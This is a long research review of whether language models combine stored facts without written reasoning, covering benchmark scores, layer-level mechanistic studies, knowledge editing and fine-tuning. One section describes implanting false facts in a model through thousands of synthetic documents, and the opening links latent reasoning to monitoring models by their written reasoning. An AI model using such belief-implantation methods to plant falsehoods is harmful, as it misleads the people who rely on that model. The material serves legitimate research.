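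Balesni and colleagues warn that a model can pass a test on real facts without combining them, because it has memorized the answer or found a shortcut. It may also fail a test on invented facts even though it can combine facts learned in pretraining, because a few hundred facts added by fine-tuning may not behave the same way. The first version of their paper, *The Two-Hop Curse*, stated in its subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C "fail to learn A→C". The revised version calls models undeniably capable of two-hop reasoning. This matters because some developers hope to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. If researchers took the failures on invented facts as a general limit, they might wrongly assume that a model has to write down every step.

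### Frontier models on real facts

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tried to avoid both kinds of error by using real facts linked in ways that people rarely write about, mostly through numbers. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). A three-hop question might require the model to work out a year, identify the actor who won an Oscar for a film released that year, and give the actor's birth year. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions such as "the 17th US president", which appear so often with the name that a model may treat them as another name for the person.

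The models had to answer immediately. In some tests, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler, which gave the models more tokens to process before answering.

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing facts explain few of these errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly when it could reason first. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he estimates a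 little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated its scores.

In Greenblatt's tests, filler helped the most capable models most, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. Allen-Zhu and Li, however, found that writing "dot dot dot dot" before an answer did not help their much smaller models.

A separate test shows that the difficulty is in chaining facts rather than in retrieving several at once. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. When he asked for the element whose atomic number was such a sum, Gemini 3 Pro was right 36.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 7.3%. The second task requires chaining because the model needs the sum before it can look up the element, whereas it can look up the two numbers independently.

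Open models show a similar pattern. Detkov and colleagues tested models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned off, using only chains in which the model knew every fact. The models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions (a compositionality gap of 36–63%) and at most 12% of four-hop questions. Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 40% on the 20 chains described earlier is within the two-hop range, but those chains included easy cases such as the Eiffel Tower, so this does not show that the small model combines facts as well as the models Detkov and colleagues tested.

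GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, can combine longer chains of facts. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, running each at least 20 times. OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the prompts required identifying a capital city from a description, finding the inventor its airport is named after, counting the letters in the inventor's surname, and naming the element with that atomic number. These four prompts differed only in how they described the city.

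| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

All four prompts have the same answer, so if Astra were just guessing a likely element, its accuracy should not fall as the description gets longer. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. He suspects that Astra's design helps, because the model passes hidden states through some of its layers more than once. The test was informal, and he chose these four prompts from the 24 because he found them instructive, so they show what Astra can sometimes do but not its average accuracy.

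The improvement from GPT-4 to Astra need not come from size alone, because successive frontier models also differ in their training and design. It therefore does not necessarily conflict with the finding that Llama 3's gap did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

### Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt

When both facts in a two-hop question are in the prompt, a model has to read and combine them but doesn't have to retrieve stored knowledge, and large models do far better. Detkov and colleagues put the facts of each chain in the prompt under invented names, along with 16 other chains of the same kind, and every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy was at least 94% with three hops, but between 4% and 29% with six. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could also draw on stored knowledge, six-hop accuracy was between 36% and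 71%.

Small models can fail even the simplest version of this task. Part 4.2 (December 2025) of the *Physics of Language Models* series that Allen-Zhu and Li began covers 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then introduced three more people, each described only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one person in the second group, so guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

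Almost every model scored within 5 points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. When a similar prompt stated the year directly, the models were right at least 99.1% of the time, so the errors did not come from misreading the prompt. Other wordings and other kinds of fact gave similar results.

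These were base models that had not been fine-tuned to answer questions, and larger models with more training may do well (Part 4.2). The result therefore does not contradict the scores of frontier models, but it makes experiments on small models harder to interpret. A small model that fails to combine two stored facts may be unable to take two steps at once even when both facts are in its prompt. This limitation cannot fully explain the failure on invented spouses, because Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success when those facts were in its prompt.

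## What happens inside the network when two facts are not combined

A model that cannot name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have failed to identify John Lennon, or it may have identified him and then failed to retrieve Yoko Ono. Researchers have tried to tell these failures apart by looking for the bridge entity, here Lennon, in the model's hidden states. They often find it even when the answer is wrong. Most of them conclude that the second lookup happens too late, in layers that cannot perform it. One team disputes that models work through the facts in that order.

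### One question through the layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six pretrained models. They concentrated on the tokens "Imagine", where the description of the performer ends, and "is", where the model has to produce the answer.

The researchers read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the hidden state of one token at one layer into a different prompt. This prompt is a list of entities with short descriptions, and the hidden state replaces the last entry. The model then continues the list. If it writes about John Lennon, the researchers conclude that the hidden state encoded him. Patchscopes can detect entities in early layers, where the logit lens usually misses them.

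When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of its description, around layer 8 of 40 on average. The final answer became readable at the last token around layer 17. In between, attention has to carry information from the end of the description to the last token. Biran and colleagues tested for this transfer in three ways, including blocking attention between the two tokens over seven layers at a time and checking whether the answer changed. Together, the tests detected the transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model.

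### When the bridge comes too late

Information moves only upward through the layers. If Lennon first becomes readable at layer 30 of a 40-layer model, the model has only ten layers left in which to find his spouse, and those layers may be unable to retrieve the marriage even though earlier ones could.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues selected two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it answered both single-fact questions correctly. They then used back-patching, which saves a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at the same token in an earlier layer while the model reruns the same prompt. This gives the model's own intermediate result another pass through layers it has already been through, without adding outside information.

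| Model | Bridge readable, correct answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired by patching the end of the description | Wrong answers repaired by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
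| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% | 62% |

The bridge was readable in 41–78% of the failures, not much less often than in the successes, and back-patching repaired 32–66% of the failures. But a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may have happened by chance. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used to answer real questions without knowing in advance which layers to choose.

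The evidence about timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and 11.9 when it was wrong. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it became readable slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so lateness can't be the whole explanation. In 33–65% of failures, Patchscopes found the correct final answer at the last token, but the model gave a different one. Those cases look more like the question in Chinese about Canada's capital, in which a wrong answer overtook the right one. Patchscopes may overcount them, though, because it makes many attempts for each hidden state.

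When back-patching succeeds, the model may have originally failed because it had too few layers left to retrieve the fact, or because the remaining layers had never learned to retrieve it. Experiments on small models trained from scratch can isolate the second possibility, because researchers choose which facts the model is trained to combine.

### Composition after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training text stated every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions and answers used only 95% of the facts.

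After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations of facts it had practiced combining had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on these new combinations was close to 100%. This kind of delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is known as grokking. Accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps on combinations of facts that had appeared only individually in training.

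They explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. Let $N$ be the number of practiced facts and $\varphi N$ the number of two-hop training questions. Memorizing everything takes

$$N_{\text{mem}} = N + \varphi N$$

entries. A model that really combines facts needs at most one copy of each fact in its lower layers, for the first step, and another in its upper layers, for the second:

$$N_{\text{comb}} \le 2N.$$

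With $\varphi = 7.2$, memorizing requires $8.2N$ entries, while the smaller solution requires at most $2N$. The model memorizes first because memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay gradually favors the smaller solution. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay sped up the change. A higher $\varphi$ also sped it up, but a larger dataset with the same $\varphi$ made no difference. With 18 two-hop questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

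Patching confirmed that the lower layers had retrieved the bridge entity by layer 5, and that the upper layers then combined it with the second relation to get the answer. This also explains why the model failed completely on two-hop questions about facts that appeared only on their own in training. If "The Skarnholm Lighthouse stands on the island of Brannoy" never serves as the second step of a training question, training pushes the model to store the fact in its lower layers, but not to store the second copy that a two-hop question would need.

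The same kind of model did learn to compare two entities, for example by age, even when it had seen their ages only in separate statements. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The difficulty is in doing one lookup after another, as in Greenblatt's tests of frontier models.

### Looking up an answer and outputting one

Zhang and colleagues trained a similar eight-layer model and tested all four combinations of practiced and unpracticed facts. The last column gives results for a model that uses its layers twice, described below.

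| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | About 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Used in two-hop training | Over 80% | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only alone | About 0% | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | About 0% | 84% |

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced these four tests and showed that practicing a fact in the first position does not teach the model to use it in the second. When the training questions used particular facts only in the first position, the model failed on exactly the questions that needed them second.

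To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. Suppose one training fact links Maren Tolvik to the lighthouse, and another links the construction company to the same lighthouse. The researchers replaced the layer-5 state in a two-hop question about Tolvik with the state produced by the second fact. Early in training, this usually stopped the model from answering correctly. Later, the model still answered correctly if the replacement came from a practiced fact, and at about the same time it began to answer new combinations of practiced facts. Swaps using facts seen only alone began to work later still, when the model also began to answer questions that use such facts as the first step.

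A consistent representation of the lighthouse doesn't help if the upper layers can't get from it to the island. When the model trains on the sentence about Brannoy alone, its lower layers have already retrieved the island by layer 5, and layers 6–8 only have to turn that result into an output. In the two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve the lighthouse instead, so layers 6–8 have to look up its island, which they were never trained to do for this fact.

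Zhang and colleagues supported this account in three ways. First, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state at layer 5 to the one at the final layer, both at the relation token. For single facts, the fit was almost perfect, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer. For two-hop questions, it was much worse. They take this as a sign that the upper layers do a more complex, nonlinear computation. But at layer 5 the bridge entity is still at another token, so the map lacks information it needs and would fit badly however simple the computation was.

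The second test avoids this problem. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the entity's position in layers 6–8, accuracy barely fell on single-fact questions but dropped to almost zero on two-hop questions. Blocking attention in the lower layers had the opposite effect. The upper layers therefore retrieve the bridge entity in two-hop questions, while single-fact questions require little retrieval there.

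Third, they trained only layers 6–8 on the facts seen alone, presenting each one as a pair of layer-5 hidden states instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on two-hop questions that used those facts in the second step, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions. It is the most direct evidence for the account, because training the missing lookup reduced the failures.

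### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower layers, a model could use the same layers for both steps. In a looped model, the hidden states pass through the same stack of layers twice, so a fact learned once is available in both passes. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it combine facts it had seen only separately, though slowly.

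As the table shows, Zhang and colleagues' looped model did much better than their ordinary one, although an appendix to their paper gives a lower figure, about 60%, for the last row. They also trained looped models on sentences made from Wikidata facts. The version based on GPT-2 scored 79% when only the second fact had been seen alone and 66% when both had. These models, too, learned from scratch, on a dense set of facts chosen to allow 7.2 two-hop training questions per fact. Zhang and colleagues cite about 0.5 per fact for a standard multi-hop dataset, which is too few for grokking.

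*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer model that ran twice with an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation. Both found the bridge entity in questions about unpracticed facts, but only the looped model then found the answer, which confirmed that depth alone does not explain the benefit of looping. Extra passes also let some models trained on chains of up to 12 facts handle chains of 19, but too many passes made their predictions worse again.

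*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the facts seen only alone concerned a separate set of 500 entities that never appeared in two-hop questions during training. A looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about entities that had appeared in such questions, but 8.3% of those about the separate set. In both groups, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass, and the model could recall each individual fact in one pass. For the separate set, the model therefore found the bridge entity but usually failed to combine it with the second fact.

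Fu and colleagues traced this to the form of the hidden state. The first pass receives clean token embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the bottom of the network. The second receives hidden states that contain much else besides the bridge entity. Between the passes, the researchers therefore mixed the bridge's hidden state $h$ with the embedding $e$ of the entity it most strongly predicted:

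$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha e.$$

Without further training, accuracy on the separate entities rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and approached 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5. A model that writes down the bridge entity before answering gets much the same benefit, because the name then enters the first layer as an ordinary token.

The form of the input may also be why Balesni and colleagues gained so little from storing marriages in Llama's lower layers and birthplaces in its upper layers. The upper layers had learned each birthplace from a name in the text, not from a spouse's identity computed by the lower layers.

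Fu and colleagues pretrained a 440-million-parameter model with a new design that includes the mixing step. It averaged 50.5% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary looped model, but those benchmarks do not measure how well a model combines stored facts. Subramani suspects that reusing layers helps GPT-6 Astra with long chains. These results are consistent with that idea, but nobody has tested it by removing the loop.

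### Answers that appear before their bridges

All of these accounts assume that the model finds the bridge first and the answer in later layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to the pretrained models GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two to four facts, and recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable.

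On two-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, the order Biran and colleagues would expect. On four-hop questions, the order reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. Among the correctly answered questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues write that there is no inversion for two-hop questions, which is true of the averages but not of many individual cases.

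They propose instead that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely answers suggested by the wording of the question, and that attention in later layers extracts the one that fits. For example, a question asking for the capital of some country could lead the model to recall capital cities before it has identified the country. On this view, resolving the two hops of a question in order is the most common route but not the only one.

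The evidence for inversion is weaker than it first appears. GPT-J showed no inversion in its four-hop averages, where the first bridge became readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. The first layer at which an entity appears is also a noisy measure. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, which may happen to mention common entities such as countries. With strict filtering, the inversion in Llama's four-hop averages shrank to 0.2 layers under one filter and 0.8 under another.

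Like information found by a probe, a readable answer may also go unused. Ye and colleagues found that the bridge entity was readable in 92% of cases while their model was still memorizing, before it could combine facts at all. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether early recall affects the answer. They added noise to the name in the question, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run:

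$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{normal}}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}).$$

In GPT-J, changing early layers at the end of the prompt had a larger effect than making changes at the name, especially in longer chains. In Llama, changes at the end had a much smaller effect than changes at the name. So the early route to the answer mattered most in GPT-J, but the answer overtook the first bridge on average only in Llama.

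### Toy models and pretrained models

Of these studies, only those by Biran and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues examined models pretrained on ordinary text. The claims about grokking, missing second copies and upper layers that only output an answer come from small models trained on artificial data. Those experiments show that a network can have learned a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it as a second step, and that training on facts in that role or using shared layers can fix this. They do not measure how often the failure occurs in a model like Llama 3, which was probably trained on many common facts in both roles. Ye and colleagues offer their results only as preliminary guidance about large models.

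The toy results still fit the "too late" account well and give a reason why later layers might lack a fact that earlier ones have. The disagreement is over how back-patching works. Biran and colleagues believe it gives the model a second chance to look up the fact, while Liu and colleagues believe it strengthens a weak early recall of the answer. Both explanations are consistent with back-patching correcting the model's answer.

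The two accounts may also apply to different failures. In 22–59% of the failures in Biran's study, Patchscopes did not detect the bridge at the end of its description, which could be the insufficient recall that Liu and colleagues describe. A failed second lookup is the more natural explanation when the bridge is readable but the answer never appears. If the answer appears but the model then outputs a different one, the error is in the final selection, which Liu and colleagues also observed in the later attention layers.

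A more decisive test would replace Lennon in the hidden state at "Imagine" with another musician and check whether the model then names that musician's spouse. Ye and colleagues ran an equivalent test on their small models, and in the middle layers the answer often changed to match the new bridge entity. The same result in a pretrained model would show that it uses the bridge entity to find the answer, regardless of whether the bridge entity or the answer becomes readable first.

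## What facts added by fine-tuning can be used for

Suppose a model has learned that Lena Hart, an invented person, is a citizen of Norway, and a developer fine-tunes it to say that she is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but it may still name the king of Norway when asked for her country's head of state. Shi gives a similar example and measures how often such edits fail in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97–100% of the new facts. Some questions used a new fact as the first step and also required a second fact, and the models gave the right immediate answer to only about 30% of these, although they had already known 86–91% of the second facts.

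Researchers use the term "knowledge editing" for replacing a fact that a model already stores. The marriages and birthplaces that Balesni and colleagues invented were new to their models, whereas an edit must also replace the old answer and update whatever depended on it.

### Testing what follows from an edit

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) takes chains of two to four facts from the database Wikidata and changes at least one fact in each chain. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, and his employer, Pixar, has its headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. A model that has learned both edits should answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator is based.

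The researchers edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used only chains of facts whose unedited facts it could recall. Each chain had three wordings of the multi-hop question, and the model had to answer only one of them correctly.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | Multi-hop questions, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
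| None (original facts) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

ROME changes the MLP in one layer, MEMIT changes several, and MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes. None of them came close to the accuracy that GPT-J had with its original facts. The results were similar for real changes, such as a new British prime minister. After MEND, the model recalled 99.0% of these updates but correctly answered only 16.0% of the multi-hop questions when it answered immediately and 38.2% with reasoning.

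*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test, RippleEdits, which checks both what should change after an edit and what should stay the same. In the paper's example, the edit adds the false claim that Nicholas Carminowe is the musician Prince's sibling.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
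| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
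| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The evaluation covered only edits that the model could recall and test questions whose original answers it had known. Even so, the editing methods' average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy was consistently high for aliases but varied widely on other tests. For example, GPT-J edited with ROME passed 53.8% of the logical generalization tests for randomly chosen entities but 5.5% for popular ones. In a sample of 200 failures by a LLaMA model edited with ROME, the model declined to answer in 45%, gave the old answer in only 20.5%, and gave some other wrong answer in the rest.

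### What newer methods reach

The models in those experiments are now old, and the average scores combine different kinds of question. To name the head of state of Hart's country, a model has to get from Hart to Japan, and then from Japan to a name that the edit never mentions. To give the citizenship of the author of a book that Hart wrote, it has to identify Hart, but the answer is "Japan", the word that fine-tuning taught it to produce. According to *PropMEND* (2025), the answer to 31.9% of the questions about consequences in its RippleEdits test set appears word for word in the edit. Shi found that 241 of 300 two-hop cases from MQuAKE ended in the newly written answer. Plain fine-tuning got 81–89% of such cases right, so a good average on MQuAKE can hide failure on questions like the one about the head of state.

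AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT that limits an edit's effect on other facts, has almost the opposite weakness. Its edits seem to work only when the question names the edited subject. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, on 100 edits to popular entities, AlphaEdit scored 48% on Compositionality I, where the new object is the bridge to a second fact, but 0% on Compositionality II, where the model first has to identify the edited subject.

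Shi compared several methods on 213 questions that use the new object as a bridge. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the share of facts about other people or things in the same relation, such as other people's citizenships, that the model still got right.

| Method | New object as bridge | Similar facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | 54% | – |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 30% | 42% |
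| CaKE | 27% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | At least 93% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 66% |

CaKE adds practice questions written by another model. LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, trains the hidden state for a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" to resemble the original model's state for "Japan". The method is based on Shi's diagnosis that ordinary fine-tuning stores the fact in a form that the second step cannot use. LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on Balesni and colleagues' questions linking invented people to real things. But it still damaged a third of the similar facts in Qwen2.5-7B and more than half in Llama 3 8B.

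Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher score for CaKE in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 87.8% of two-hop questions after CaKE. They graded free-form answers, which could include intermediate steps, whereas Shi allowed at most ten tokens. Shi also found that CaKE improved results only on questions whose answers were already stated in its training text.

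Li and colleagues also checked whether edited models retract the new answer after giving it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might answer Rome and then change its answer to Paris. CaKE's edits led to such retractions for 28.6% of the facts in the two-hop chains. Li and colleagues' method, CODE, reduced this to 2.2% when it used similar practice questions, but its two-hop accuracy was lower, at 77.3%. CODE gives one copy of the model a story about why the fact changed (for instance, a diplomatic agreement moved the tower to Rome) and trains another copy to answer the same way without the story.

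Some researchers argue that retraction is inherent in overwriting isolated facts, because when they began an unedited Qwen model's reply with the new answer, the model retracted it 95.6% of the time. But that model had never learned the new fact and was correcting an error, so the result is weak evidence about edited models.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Cohen and colleagues got their best scores by putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", instead of editing the model. LLaMA's average was 29 points higher with this method than with ROME. Zhong and colleagues also left the model unchanged and stored the edits in an external memory, where GPT-J could look up facts one step at a time. It answered 38.9% of the multi-hop questions when the memory held the edits for a single question, but 14.2% when it held those for 3,000.

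Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a more controlled comparison between fine-tuning a model on a set of invented facts and putting the same facts in its prompt. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and scored it by whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

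Gemini performed much as GPT-3 had on Berglund's facts about invented celebrities. It answered the reverse questions almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost never answered them correctly after being fine-tuned on the facts, even though guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the question.

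The difference was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words. For example, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The prompt again had a large advantage on syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", which imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning still did better than chance, perhaps because some syllogisms can be solved by associating words that appear together.

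Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, again replacing the real words with nonsense words. In this set, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. They suggest that related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. If a model is trained on the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings may help it infer that eagles are birds. Putting the facts in the prompt helped very little when the training text stated only a category's parent category and the model had to infer everything else about it.

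One remedy is to have a model draw inferences from the training text in its prompt, then add them to the text used for fine-tuning. With one prompt, the model is told to rephrase and reverse each sentence. With another, it is given the whole training set along with one document and told to list everything that follows from combining them. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well as having the facts in the prompt, and often better.

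As with EntiGraph, the model may memorize the added conclusions as further facts. The experiments also used only one model, and the nonsense words may have made reasoning from the prompt harder than ordinary names would have.

### Thousands of documents about one fact

Models can use fine-tuned facts much more widely than these results suggest when the training text is large and varied. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They call the method synthetic document fine-tuning.

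One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used it in three kinds of task:

- practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven
- questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries
- rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run

Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models trained on the documents applied most of the false facts in all three kinds of task. A persuasive prompt also worked, but AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. Training on paraphrases of the description generalized less well than training on varied documents.

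When another model argued against the implanted facts for four turns, the trained models also usually defended them, while prompted models often gave them up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two approaches by training models to accept whatever a special section of the prompt stated. Facts in that section influenced these models more than facts in an ordinary prompt did, but the models gave them up under repeated challenge more easily than models trained on synthetic documents did.

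The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, and the belief even affected its estimate of the chance of finding exoplanets. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could distinguish most implanted false facts from true statements, but not the most plausible ones, which were mainly invented recent events. A successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe may be detecting other traces left by the synthetic documents.

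These results are consistent with the failures on two-hop questions. The descriptions included background and likely implications, so the model may have read some of the tested consequences during training. It could also write at length before reaching a conclusion. Shi's models were trained on one sentence and six paraphrases, and had to answer immediately. Slocum and colleagues show that fine-tuning can make a fact widely usable by training on far more than the fact itself.

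### Facts that can be recalled but not built on

New facts may also depend on knowledge the model already has. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call a fact active if it helps a model learn something beyond the fact itself, and inert if the model can recall it but cannot build on it in a given task.

Their test starts with something the model knows, such as the continent of each place, and assigns each continent an arbitrary animal. For example, Europe might be assigned the crab and Asia the zebra. The researchers then train the model on statements from a fictional book in which the emblem of Paris is the crab and the emblem of Tokyo is the zebra. The text never mentions continents or the rule. The researchers then ask for the emblem of Munich, which was not in the text. The model should answer "crab" if it has used its knowledge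 of continents, but it has no basis for choosing if it has only memorized the pairs.

They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned the training pairs perfectly, but accuracy on new subjects varied greatly between relations. To explain the variation, Mehri and Schütze measured two properties of each model before fine-tuning. Recall was its accuracy on the original relation, such as choosing "Europe" over the other continents after "Paris is located in". Linear readability was the accuracy of a simple probe that predicts the continent from the hidden state for "Paris":

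$$p(\text{continent} \mid \text{Paris}) = \text{softmax}(Wz + b).$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state compressed to 16 numbers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned from other places. The researchers subtracted the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They then calculated the correlation, across the 70 relations, between each property and accuracy on new subjects. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

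| Property before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy on new subjects | After controlling for the other property |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87–0.92 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 | 0.40–0.58 |

Across the 11 models, readability still had a correlation of 0.70–0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of web text.

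Recall probably predicts less because a model can recall that Paris and Munich are in Europe without representing the two names similarly. The words "is located in" may trigger a separate lookup for each city. The training text about emblems doesn't contain those words, so the model can extend "crab" from Paris to Munich most easily if the hidden states for the two names already have something in common. A linear probe detects this kind of common feature. The models' errors fit this explanation. Of the wrong animals the models gave, 21.5% corresponded to one of the probe's three highest-ranked answers, and 11.5% to one of the original model's top three in the recall test. Shuffling the errors among subjects reduced these figures to 8.8% and 7.3%.

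All of this evidence is correlational. Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a relation more readable helps new facts built on it generalize better. We should also expect some correlation because the probe and the fine-tuned model do similar tasks. Both learn labels for some subjects and have to apply them to others, whereas the recall test involves no new learning.

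## Where fine-tuning stores a fact and where later steps read it

Two studies from 2026 trace models' failure to use fine-tuned facts to where in the network training stores them and in what form. In both studies, changing a single hidden state corrected many wrong answers. The studies propose different remedies, and in the second study's tests, the first study's remedy did no better than plain fine-tuning.

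### The knowing–using gap

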